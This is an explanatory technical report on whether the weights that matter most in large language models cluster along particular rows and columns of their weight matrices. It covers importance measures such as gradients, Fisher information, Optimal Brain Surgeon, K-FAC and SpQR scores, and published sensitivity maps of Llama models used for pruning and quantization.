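# Whether the important weights of large language models cluster in particular rows and columns

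## What do the rows and columns of a weight matrix stand for?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, or token, from the tokens before it. Its weights, billions of numbers arranged in rectangular tables called matrices, hold what it learned in training. Some of these weights matter far more than others, so changing one may ruin the model's answers while changing another may have no effect. Researchers have asked whether the important weights are scattered through the matrices or clustered in particular rows and columns.

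Some weights matter far more than others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, deleted weights from Llama-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, and measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. Lower is better, and a model that always split its probability evenly between ten tokens, including the correct one, would score 10. The intact model scored 5.67 on a test set of Wikipedia text. Deleting 7,000 of its largest weights raised the score to 6.08. Restoring those weights and deleting a single other one raised it to 1,211, and the model wrote gibberish, even though some of the 7,000 were larger than that one weight.

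A weight's size is evidently a poor guide to its importance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that zeroing single weights already published as important raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five models tested. In five other models, the researchers chose the weights by size alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect.

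Engineers alter weights to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Pruning deletes weights, either one at a time or by whole rows, columns and larger units. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. Both work better when engineers know where to find the weights that can't be deleted or rounded without harming the model.

### One row per output, one column per input

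A weight matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers y by the rule y = Wx. Written out for output number i, the rule is

$$y_i = W_{i1}x_1 + W_{i2}x_2 + W_{i3}x_3 + \dots$$

Take a matrix with two rows and three columns, and let the three inputs be 1, 2 and 10:

| | Column 1 (input 1) | Column 2 (input 2) | Column 3 (input 10) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 34 |
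| Row 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 27 |

Row 1 is used only to compute the upper output, which is 2×1 + 1×2 + 3×10. Column 3 multiplies the third input for both outputs. Setting row 1 to zero makes the upper output 0 and leaves the lower one at 27, while setting only column 3 to zero changes the outputs to 4 and 7. A single weight, where a row and a column cross, affects only how much one input contributes to one output.

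The example also shows that a larger weight does not always contribute more to an output. The largest weight in the table, 4, contributes 8 to the lower output, while the 2 beside it contributes 20 because it multiplies a larger input.

### The residual stream

In a real model, the inputs and outputs have specific roles. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same layout. Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight model, has 32 layers, and the largest Llama 3 has 126 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). For each token, a vector passes up through the stack, and in the 8B model it has 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each of its coordinates is called a dimension.

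Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. A block reads the stream by multiplying it by one or more matrices. It then does some computation, multiplies the result by a last matrix, and writes to the stream by adding the product to it. At any depth, a token's stream is therefore its starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added.

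A dimension keeps its index from the bottom of the model to the top because each block's output is added to the residual stream entry by entry. Entry 2533 of the output is added to entry 2533 of the stream, and every later block reads it at that index. The normalization step before each block rescales the entries but does not move them.

Published coordinates support this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports extremely large internal values in just two dimensions of Llama-2-7B's residual stream, 1415 and 2533, which stay largely constant through the middle layers. The weight that Yu and colleagues list as destructive to remove from the same model has output index 2533 in the matrix that writes the feed-forward result in layer 1 (counting from zero). Both papers likewise identify dimension 4743 in Llama-2-13B.

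### Heads and channels

An attention block contains multiple heads, which are small attention mechanisms that run in parallel. For each head, three matrices turn a token's stream into three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head scores how much a token should draw on an earlier one by taking the dot product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key. It then uses these scores to take a weighted average of the value vectors.

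The query, key and value matrices all take the residual stream as input, so each column corresponds to one dimension of the stream, and each row corresponds to one coordinate within one attention head. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads of 128 coordinates each, so rows 0 to 127 of its query matrix make up the first head, the next 128 rows the second, and so on. Its key and value matrices have only 1,024 rows each because the model has eight key and value heads, each shared by four query heads.

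The output matrix has the opposite orientation. It takes in the averaged values from all the heads and writes to the stream, so its columns correspond to head coordinates and its rows to stream dimensions. Elhage and colleagues divide this matrix into blocks of columns, one per head, and show that the attention layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate contributions. An engineer can therefore remove a head by deleting its block of columns from the output matrix, after which its rows in the query matrix have no use.

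The feed-forward block has three matrices, with the names gate, up and down. In the form that Llama and many other models use, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\,].$$

The gate and up matrices each turn the 4,096 dimensions into a longer list, which has 14,336 numbers in Llama 3 8B. The block passes the gate's list through SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, an operation written as a circled dot, and the down matrix brings the product back to 4,096 dimensions.

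Each position in the longer list is a hidden unit, or channel. In *Supernodes and Halos*, Cherilyn and Safaai (2026) define channel i together with its weights, which are row i of the gate matrix, row i of the up matrix and column i of the down matrix. The two rows determine a single number for the current token. The channel multiplies the column's 4,096 entries by that number and adds the result to the stream, so it adds nothing when the number is zero.

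The sizes below are those that *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists for Llama 3 8B.

| Matrix | A row stands for | A column stands for | Rows × columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | a coordinate of a query head | a dimension | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Key | a coordinate of a key head | a dimension | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Value | a coordinate of a value head | a dimension | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| Output | a dimension | a coordinate of a head | 4,096 × 4,096 |
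| Gate | a channel | a dimension | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Up | a channel | a dimension | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Down | a dimension | a channel | 4,096 × 14,336 |

The same cause can therefore look different in different matrices. If one dimension of the stream were vital to the model, it would appear as a sensitive column in the five matrices that read from the stream and a sensitive row in the two that write to it, possibly in many layers at once. A vital channel would appear as a row in gate and up and a column in down, but only in one layer, because every layer has its own channels. The destructive weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, an open model, illustrate the difference. They are in the down matrices of four layers, all in row 269 but in four unrelated columns.

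This layout is still standard, and the models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) have the same seven matrices per layer. *LIMINAL* (2025) describes an exception, DeepSeek V3, which first projects the attention inputs into a smaller shared space, so some of its matrices have an axis that indexes neither heads nor dimensions. Most of its layers also replace the single feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward blocks that each have their own channels. Each token uses only a few of these experts.

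### What would count as clustering

The order of the rows and columns in a weight matrix is mostly an accident of training. If channels 10 and 5,000 are exchanged by swapping the corresponding rows in gate and up and the corresponding columns in down, the model still computes exactly the same function. The same holds for two dimensions of the stream, provided the swap covers everything that reads from the stream or writes to it. Two sensitive weights that lie side by side may therefore be no more related than any other pair, and reordering can scatter a patch of such weights, so it is usually wrong to picture a cluster as a patch in the matrix. Reordering never changes whether two weights share a row or column, and clustering along an axis refers only to this sharing.

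The attention matrices contain exceptions. Each head's coordinates are adjacent, so a band of 128 sensitive rows in the query matrix may well be one head. Llama-style models also encode word order by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates at speeds that change steadily along the head, so a row's position within its head has some meaning in those two matrices.

The down matrix of Llama 3 8B has about 58.7 million weights. A study of sensitive weights could measure how much harm altering each one does and mark the worst 0.01%, about 5,900 weights. The study could have three outcomes.

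If sensitivity is spread evenly, the marked weights will account for little more than 0.01% of the total harm, and deleting them will do about as much harm as deleting any other 5,900 weights.

The harm might instead be concentrated in scattered weights. The marked weights would then account for a large share of the harm but could be anywhere in the matrix, with an average of 1.4 per row. By chance alone, only about one such matrix in ninety would have a row with ten or more marked weights.

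The sensitive weights might instead be concentrated in a few rows or columns, with hundreds in each of these and none in most others. A real matrix can combine this pattern with scattered sensitive weights. The two patterns are easy to confuse when testing removes a whole row or column at a time, because a single weight whose removal damages the model makes its entire row and column look important.

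Importance is unlikely to be spread evenly across the weights. The contrast in Llama-7B is evidence against an even spread, and Cui and Wang (2024) found in *Cherry on Top* that, across several model families and sizes, a small subset of weights has a disproportionate influence while the vast majority have very little. Their finding doesn't show where the influential weights are. In *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) mapped the effects of changing weights in Llama-2-7B and a similar model, Zephyr. They report that the changes with severe effects "tended to cluster along axes".

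Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some dimensions of the stream are special in practice. This is somewhat surprising because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, mixing every dimension with every other, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged by also rotating all the matrices that touch it. That suggests no single dimension should be special. Special channels are less surprising, because SiLU and the multiplication act on each channel separately, so channels can swap places but generally cannot be blended.

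### Which axis is the row?

Studies differ in whether a row of a weight matrix stands for an output or an input, so anyone comparing them has to check. In this report, a row always stands for an output and a column for an input, whatever layout a paper uses. This matches PyTorch's *Linear*, the standard building block in model code, which stores a weight matrix with the output index first. Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities* notes that the corresponding layer in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has transposed weights, so a row in a GPT-2 file is a column here. The formulas in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* also use rows for inputs and columns for outputs.

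The destructive weight in Llama-7B has the coordinates [3968, 7003], which in PyTorch's order means row 3968 and column 7003. A figure caption by Yu and colleagues mistakenly swaps the two, giving 7003 as the row, although the down matrix has only 4,096 rows. It also calls both indices channels, but only 7003 is a channel in the sense of a hidden unit, while 3968 is a dimension of the residual stream.

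Hu and colleagues transposed the images of the gate and up matrices in their figures for easier viewing. This puts the channels along the same edge of the picture as in the down matrix, but a stripe that looks like a row of the gate matrix is actually a column.

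## How is a weight's importance measured, and why might it follow rows and columns?

The most direct way to measure a weight's importance is to set it to zero, run the model on some text and record the change in the loss. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined a weight's saliency as this change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, write the same measure for language models as

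$$I(w) = |L - L_{w=0}|,$$

where $L$ is the loss of the intact model and $L_{w=0}$ is the loss without the weight.

Researchers can test a few chosen weights this way, as Yu and colleagues did in Llama-7B, but they can't test them all because each weight needs its own run. At one run per second, testing a single down matrix of Llama 3 8B would take almost two years, and testing the whole model would take about 250. Le Cun and colleagues thought the method too laborious even for their network of 2,578 adjustable weights.

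Even with unlimited computing power, deleting weights one at a time would not fully measure their importance. If two weights do the same job, deleting either one may be harmless even though deleting both ruins the model. Deletion is also usually a much larger change than rounding, so a weight whose deletion harms the model may be safe to round.

### Size and slope

The substitute that needs the least computation is the weight's magnitude, |w|, which can be found without running the model on any text. It doesn't account for the inputs that the weight multiplies or what happens to the output afterwards. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting weights in order of magnitude raised the training error far more than deleting them in order of estimated saliency. Magnitude still carried some information, because deleting weights at random raised the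 error too much to show on the same plot.

A better estimate uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients of all the weights at once. Multiplying the slope by the distance to zero gives a first-order estimate of the harm from deletion:

$$I(w) \approx \left| w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|.$$

Papers often shorten this to |gw|, but below, g stands for a different gradient.

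Zhang and colleagues added up these scores while training Llama-2 further on six languages, then deleted the highest-scoring 3% of weights in each matrix. Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all eleven languages they report in detail. Deleting a random 3% raised it by 6% to 17%, and deleting the lowest-scoring 3% hardly changed it. The score can therefore be used to identify important weights, at least as a group.

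The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong. If the loss is (w − 3)² and training has brought w to 3, the slope is zero and so is the estimate, yet deleting the weight (setting it to zero) raises the loss by 9. Average gradients are also small at the end of training, because training moves the weights toward a point where the slope is zero. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value at each step before adding, so that positive and negative values don't cancel to a total near zero.

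Le Cun and colleagues instead dropped the slope and used the curvature h, the second derivative of the loss, to estimate the damage from deleting a weight w as ½hw². In the example, h is 2 and the estimate is exactly 9. In their digit network, the sum of these estimates matched the real damage until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. After that, interactions between the deleted weights made the estimates too low.

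### Squared gradients

Curvature is expensive to compute in a large model, so researchers often use the mean squared gradient,

$$F_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2\right],$$

where ℓ is the loss on one token and E is the average over tokens. Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. These values are the diagonal of a larger table, the Fisher information matrix. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, explain that this matrix coincides in important cases with a standard approximation to the curvature, so ½Fw² can replace ½hw².

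Strictly, the Fisher matrix uses next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, but most researchers use the tokens that actually come next in the text, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) warns that the two can lead to very different behaviour when used to train a network.

The squared gradient alone compares the effects of equally small changes to every weight, regardless of the weight's size, so it suits rounding better than deletion. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a channel's row in the up matrix and halving its column in the down matrix doesn't change the model's output, but it cuts the squared gradients in the row to a quarter and quadruples those in the column. The first-order estimate stays the same because the change in each weight offsets the change in its gradient.

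In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a measure that is also unaffected by such rescaling. For a single weight, it divides the squared gradient of the model's chosen answer by the average squared gradient over all possible answers. Zeroing the 1% of weights with the highest scores in Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, lowered its accuracy on four-choice geography questions below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing a random 5% had little effect.

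### Proportional changes

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, return to the first-order estimate but keep its sign. Their score for a weight w is

$$\mathrm{WAG}(w) = -\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

They prove that it measures sensitivity to proportional changes. If each weight $w_k$ changes by a small fraction $\epsilon_k$, the loss changes by

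$$\Delta \ell = -\sum_k \epsilon_k\,\mathrm{WAG}(w_k) + O(\|\epsilon\|^2).$$

This follows because the weight moves by $\epsilon_k w_k$, and multiplying this by the slope gives the change in the loss. If a weight with a score of −5 grew by 1%, the loss would rise by about 0.05. Equivalently, the score is minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size. Datta and colleagues also prove that, among small proportional changes of the same total size, the loss rises most when each weight's fractional change is proportional to minus its score.

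Deleting a weight changes it by −100%, which is too large a change for the theorem to cover. When Datta and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest scores in three models of 3 to 12 billion weights, the models collapsed, just as they did when the team deleted the weights with the highest scores. By the formula, deleting a weight with a very negative score should instead lower the loss.

The scores are still useful for finding fragile weights. Deleting about 1,500 weights chosen by score, or one in two million, reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy to nearly zero on most of the tests. Deleting the same number chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did less damage. In one example, after 8,000 weights chosen by score were deleted, Qwen3-4B kept repeating a name from a maths problem. It solved the problem when the deleted weights were chosen by either of the other two methods.

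### Letting the other weights compensate

All of these measures hold the rest of the model fixed. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, asked how much harm remains after the other weights have adjusted to the deletion. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian matrix H, which contains the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. The remaining harm from deleting weight q is

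$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, each with curvature 1, and a cross term of 0.9 because their inputs are nearly alike. Deleting one weight, of value w, without adjusting the other raises the loss by 0.5w². If the other weight is adjusted to compensate, the loss rises by only 0.095w², less than a fifth as much, because the diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian is 1/0.19. If the cross term were zero, the increase would be ½hw², where h is the deleted weight's curvature. Ranking weights by magnitude assumes both that the cross terms are zero and that all weights have the same curvature.

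Hassibi and Stork tested the three methods on a nine-weight network that had learned the exclusive-or function, training it several times from different starting points. Only their own method chose the right weight to delete every time. In the example they illustrate, retraining could not repair the networks pruned by the other two methods.

A full Hessian is out of the question for a language model. Earlier compression methods had made the idea practical by replacing the model's loss with the squared error in the output of one matrix, and Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, adopted this approach. SpQR is a quantization method that keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Its sensitivity score is the smallest output error possible after rounding one weight and freely adjusting all the others:

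$$s_{ij} = \frac{\left(W_{ij} - \mathrm{quant}(W_{ij})\right)^2}{2\,[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}}.$$

Here quant(W_ij) is the rounded weight, and X holds the matrix's inputs for a sample of text, with one column per token. The published formula omits the index jj, which is needed to match Hassibi and Stork's formula.

### Why rows and columns should appear

The squared gradient has a structure that follows from the rule y = Wx. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of one token's loss with respect to output i. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through output i, and that output changes by $x_j$ for each unit of change in the weight. By the chain rule,

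$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i x_j, \qquad \text{or for the whole matrix,} \qquad \nabla_W \ell = g x^\top.$$

This table of products is the outer product of the output gradient and the input. Squaring each entry gives $g_i^2 x_j^2$, the product of two factors, one that depends only on the row and one that depends only on the column.

Averaging over tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i^2 x_j^2] = \mathbb{E}[g_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] + \mathrm{Cov}(g_i^2, x_j^2).$$

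If the sizes of the inputs and gradients are roughly independent, the covariance is close to zero and only the product remains. Columns are then sensitive if their inputs are usually large, and rows are sensitive if their outputs have large gradients.

Take a matrix with two rows and three columns. Let the mean squared inputs, or second moments, be 100, 1 and 1, and let those of the output gradients be 4 and 1. The expected squared gradients are:

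| | Column 1 (100) | Column 2 (1) | Column 3 (1) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (4) | 400 | 4 | 4 | 408 |
| Row 2 (1) | 100 | 1 | 1 | 102 |
| Column total | 500 | 5 | 5 | 510 |

Column 1 holds 98% of the total importance and row 1 holds 80%. An input just ten times as large as the others can produce the concentration in the column, because the measure squares the input.

The product form predicts stripes only if the inputs or the gradients are uneven, because equally large inputs and equally large gradients would make every entry the same. Language models have very uneven inputs because a few dimensions of the residual stream carry extremely large values. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Channel Dimensions to Isolate Outliers for Low-Bit Weight Quantization*, found that columns with such inputs tended to have large squared gradients in Llama-2-7B. In some query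 and key matrices, however, sensitive rows dominated despite the large inputs, so the inputs alone do not determine the pattern.

Weight-adjusted scores have a related structure. For one token, the score is $-W_{ij} g_i x_j$, so variation in the weights' own values makes the row and column stripes less regular. The scores in row i add up to $-g_i y_i$, the negative of the output's value times its gradient. This total can be small even when the individual scores are large, because positive and negative scores cancel.

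### When the inputs and gradients are related

The independence assumption can fail in a way that changes the whole pattern. Suppose a matrix with two inputs and two outputs receives two equally common kinds of token. For the first kind, the squared inputs are 100 and 0 and the squared gradients are 4 and 0. For the second kind, the order is reversed in both. The averages are 50 for each input and 2 for each output, so the product form predicts 100 everywhere. The actual values are:

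| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 200 |

A strong relation between inputs and gradients can produce scattered sensitive weights without making any row or column stand out. This could happen in feed-forward channels that are active only on particular tokens.

AdamW, a common training algorithm, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and these averages provide some evidence about how well the product form fits. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) describes them as a constant times a row factor times a column factor, fitted to their logarithms. It cautions that a good fit on this scale does not make the original table an exact product. Logarithms shrink the largest values, so the fit could still be good even if a handful of weights, the ones of most interest here, were a hundred times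 as sensitive as it predicts.

*Adafactor* (Shazeer and Stern, 2018) had earlier used the product form to save memory during training. Its algorithm stores only the row and column sums of the squared gradients and estimates each entry as its row sum times its column sum, divided by the total. For a down matrix in Llama 3 8B, this replaces 58.7 million numbers with 18,432. The method recovers the first example exactly, since 408 × 500 / 510 is 400. In the example with two kinds of token, it would incorrectly give 100 for all four entries.

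Software usually computes the gradient for a whole passage, which is the sum of its tokens' outer products. Squaring this sum adds cross terms between tokens. These average out if the tokens' gradients are unrelated, but otherwise they are another reason the product form is inexact.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

The squared gradient treats weights one at a time. The full Fisher matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, equal to the average product of their gradients, so it contains information about the effect of changing weights together. For a single down matrix in Llama 3 8B, it would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries.

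Martens and Grosse found a compact approximation while looking for a faster way to train networks. Their method, Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature or K-FAC, uses two much smaller matrices:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

A has an entry for each pair of inputs and G has one for each pair of outputs. Together they have about 222 million entries for the same down matrix. K-FAC approximates each entry of the Fisher matrix by an entry of A times an entry of G. For the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ paired with itself, this is $A_{jj}G_{ii}$, the same product of a column factor and a row factor as above.

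*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that the outer product in K-FAC follows exactly from the chain rule, while the independence of inputs and gradients is an assumption. Martens and Grosse call this assumption a major approximation and do not expect it to become exact under any realistic conditions. They show that its error consists of higher-order statistics that vanish when the inputs and gradients are jointly Gaussian. In a small digit classifier, the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the true matrix. This is weak evidence about language models, because the classifier's hidden layers had only 20 units each, and in language models a few inputs are enormous and the distributions are far from Gaussian.

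K-FAC has nevertheless worked well for pruning language models. van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, combine it with Optimal Brain Surgeon to estimate the harm from removing a single weight, a whole row r or a whole column c, after the remaining weights have adjusted:

$$L_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{2\,[G^{-1}]_{ii}[A^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad L_r = \frac{w_r^\top A\, w_r}{2\,[G^{-1}]_{rr}}, \qquad L_c = \frac{w_c^\top G\, w_c}{2\,[A^{-1}]_{cc}}.$$

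In the second formula, $w_r$ is the row's list of weights, and $w_r^\top A w_r$ is the mean square of the row's output. Removing a row therefore does more damage if its output is usually large and the loss is sensitive to that output. The third formula swaps the roles of inputs and gradients. Using these formulas, van der Ouderaa and colleagues removed whole rows and columns that made up 20% to 30% of Llama-2-7B and several older models, with negligible loss of performance.

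### Why measures can disagree about rows

SpQR's score includes the inputs, through X, and the rounding errors, but not the output gradients. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues criticize pruning methods based on output error for this omission, and Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2026) call such methods "gradient-blind" in *Two for the Price of One*. *GuidedQuant* (2025) similarly points out that, in quantization, plain output error counts errors in all outputs equally, regardless of how much each output affects the loss.

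In K-FAC's notation, a change Δ to the weight matrix raises the loss by an amount proportional to

$$\mathrm{Tr}(G\,\Delta A\,\Delta^\top),$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Replacing G with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, leaves the output error. Replacing A as well leaves the sum of the squared changes to the weights. For the 2 × 3 example, if every weight changes by the same amount and the inputs are uncorrelated, the three versions give:

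| Information used | Share of column 1 | Share of row 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight changes only | 33% | 50% |
| Inputs | 98% | 50% |
| Inputs and output gradients | 98% | 80% |

Compensation does not change the second line because, when inputs are uncorrelated, adjusting the other weights cannot reduce the error. The two data-based measures agree about columns, but only the one that uses gradients identifies the sensitive row. If rounding errors were twice as large in row 2 as in row 1, row 2 would even account for 80% of the total output error.

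Rows can still stand out in SpQR's score, but because of how their weights are rounded. Conventional quantization rounds all the weights in a row, or in a segment of it, to one shared set of evenly spaced values. Suppose a row's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and are rounded to eight values, using three bits. Adding one weight of 1.0 stretches the range from 0.2 to 1.1, so the gaps between the values become 5.5 times as wide, and the largest possible squared rounding error grows about thirtyfold for every weight in the row. A row that looks sensitive by this measure may therefore contain one very large weight and have no special effect on the loss.

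Dai and colleagues' measure can hide column patterns. When a weight's score is computed from a single token, the squared input appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so every weight in a row gets the same score. The cancellation is not exact for prompts with many tokens, but a map of this measure could still show much weaker columns than a map of squared gradients from the same model.

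The missing gradients appear to matter in practice. Makni and colleagues pruned Qwen3.8-27B by removing two of every four consecutive weights, once with a method that uses both inputs and gradients and once with SparseGPT, which uses only inputs. The perplexity gap between the pruned and intact models was over 25% smaller with the first method. The two methods also use different algorithms to choose and adjust the weights, so the gradients may not account for all of the gain.

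### What a fair test of clustering needs

A row that is sensitive under one measure may not be under another, so any claim about clustering has to be tied to a specific measure. It also needs a null model, a calculation of what the matrix would look like if position made no difference. One simple method is to shuffle the measured sensitivities randomly among the positions and recalculate the row and column totals. Repeating this many times shows how much concentration chance produces.

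The 2 × 3 example shows why this is necessary. Row 1 holds 80% of the total, but nearly all of that comes from one weight, whose value is 400. Whichever row a shuffle puts that weight in will hold at least 79%, so row 1's share is weak evidence of clustering. Column 1 is only slightly better evidence, because 400 and 100 land in the same column in one shuffle out of five.

Random deletions, like those of Zhang and colleagues, test whether a measure finds important weights, but not whether those weights share rows or columns.

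In a matrix with tens of millions of weights, even a trivial unevenness will exceed what shuffling produces by chance, so a study should report the size of the effect, such as the share held by the top 1% of columns before and after shuffling. It should shuffle values only within their own matrix, since some matrices are more sensitive overall than others. To test columns separately from rows, it can shuffle values only within each row, which preserves the row totals. To look for individual weights that stand out beyond their row and column, it can compare each value with the product that Adafactor would predict.

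A shuffle test can show that important weights are not randomly placed, but it cannot show that the pattern comes from the model. Dettmers and colleagues mapped sensitivity in Llama-65B and found extra isolated sensitive weights toward the right-hand columns. They attribute these to their quantization algorithm, which rounds the columns in order and adjusts the later ones to compensate, so errors build up on the right. A shuffle test would detect this pattern even though the model itself may have nothing unusual in those columns.

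## Where do the sensitive weights lie on a map of the matrix?

In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues mapped the sensitivity of individual weights in Llama-65B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They ran the model on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of web text. Then they rounded the weights to three bits with GPTQ, the column-by-column algorithm that SpQR builds on. Their maps show each weight's SpQR score, which is based on output error.

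The error was spread very unevenly across the weights. In some cases, 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the error. The most sensitive weights tended to form small groups in the attention matrices, but they were often isolated in the feed-forward matrices.

### Rows, columns and heads

Some rows were sensitive along their whole length and others only in segments. In the attention matrices, some of these segments matched particular heads. Some columns were sensitive in every row. These tended to be the columns that multiply activation outliers, the extremely large values found in a few dimensions. Outliers also tended to occur with sensitive rows in the previous layer. This would follow if a single dimension of the residual stream were responsible for both, but the match was not strict.

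The query, key and output matrices also had regular stripes 128 weights wide, the width of one attention head. The stripes were horizontal in the query and key matrices and vertical in the output matrix, as expected from the layout of the heads. The value and feed-forward matrices had no such stripes.

The query and key matrices also had a finer pattern that repeated every 64 rows. This matches the rotation that encodes word order, in which coordinates 64 places apart turn at the same speed. The slowly rotating coordinates were usually more sensitive. Dettmers and colleagues' educated guess is that fast coordinates depend more on a token's position, for example when a head attends to the previous token, and less on weights that represent content.

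Each layer also had isolated sensitive weights outside these patterns. To see how much these mattered, Dettmers and colleagues kept some weights at full precision, choosing them individually, by whole rows or by whole columns. Perplexity fell fastest when they chose weights individually, even after counting the memory needed to store the positions. This is only weak evidence against clustering, because individual choice can keep just the most sensitive weights in a sensitive row.

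### Patterns that come from the rounding

Dettmers and colleagues suspected that GPTQ caused the extra isolated weights on the right-hand side of the maps, and they tested this. In the last layer's up matrix, the last 100 columns were more sensitive on average than the first 100. The difference disappeared when GPTQ rounded the columns in a random order, so it came from the rounding order rather than the model itself. The rounding order doesn't explain the isolated weights further left.

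Dettmers and colleagues also varied how many weights share a rounding scale. The main maps used one scale for each row. When they used a separate scale for every 128 weights in the query matrix of layer 40, a band 128 columns wide became much more sensitive than the rest of the matrix. The band contained one input with unusually high variance, and that input's column made the whole band look sensitive across all 8,192 rows.

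A band of 128 columns may therefore be an attention head or a rounding group. The head stripes in the main maps can't be rounding groups, because those maps had no groups within a row.

Deeper layers had more of the very sensitive weights, and the first layers had less rounding error on average. Dettmers and colleagues point out that these comparisons mean little by themselves, because the outputs of different layers vary by different amounts.

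The maps of whole matrices can also mislead. They are shrunk to fit into one picture, so each point shows only the highest score in a square of 32 × 32 weights. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix becomes a grid of 256 × 256 points, so 256 sensitive weights scattered over 32 neighbouring rows, one in each square, could look like one solid row. The close-up maps don't have this problem because they show individual weights.

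### What the stripes can show about heads

Dettmers and colleagues suggest that the striped heads may have more important functions. Their score can't establish this for the query and key matrices, because only rounding errors can make a row stand out in it. The horizontal stripes therefore most likely mark heads whose query and key weights cover a wide range, whether or not the loss depends on them. The same applies to the pattern that repeats every 64 rows.

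The vertical stripes in the output matrix are better evidence of a difference between heads, because each column there belongs to a head, and a head that produces large values gives its columns large inputs. The score still doesn't measure how much the loss depends on the head's output.

Heads may differ in importance in the value matrix even though no stripes appear there. The matrix's rows all share the same inputs, so a vital head and a useless one would get similar scores if their weights had similar ranges.

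### Rows or columns?

Heo and colleagues mapped weight sensitivity in Llama-2-7B in 2023 using squared gradients, which don't depend on rounding. They drew each matrix with its inputs down the side, so their sensitive rows are columns in PyTorch's order.

The largest activations occurred at the inputs to the query, key and value matrices and to the down matrix. The link between such inputs and sensitive columns agrees with the maps of Llama-65B. Matrices without activation outliers could have a mixture of sensitive rows and columns. Even in the same type of matrix, rows could stand out in one layer and columns in another.

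In some query and key matrices, rows dominated despite large inputs. This supports the idea that certain rows matter more to the loss, which the SpQR score could not show. But Heo and colleagues did not group these rows by head, so their maps don't confirm the 128-row stripes. Like Dettmers and colleagues, they plotted only the highest value in each square of weights, using 16 × 16 squares. They did not report what share of the total sensitivity the dominant rows or columns held.

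They also tested the pattern indirectly by rounding each matrix in two ways. Weights that shared a scale came from the same row in one version and from the same column in the other, and an algorithm kept the version with the smaller output error. Sharing a scale within a column confines the effect of a difficult input to that column's groups. If sensitive columns were the main problem everywhere, the column version would always have the smaller error.

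The choice of version varied between matrices, between the 7B and 70B models, and between general text and mathematics. Choosing between the versions reduced the error by up to a factor of six. Most of the reduction came from the early layers, and the error fell most in the value matrices, followed by the down matrices. The test uses output error, so it is informative about columns with large inputs but not about rows that matter to the loss.

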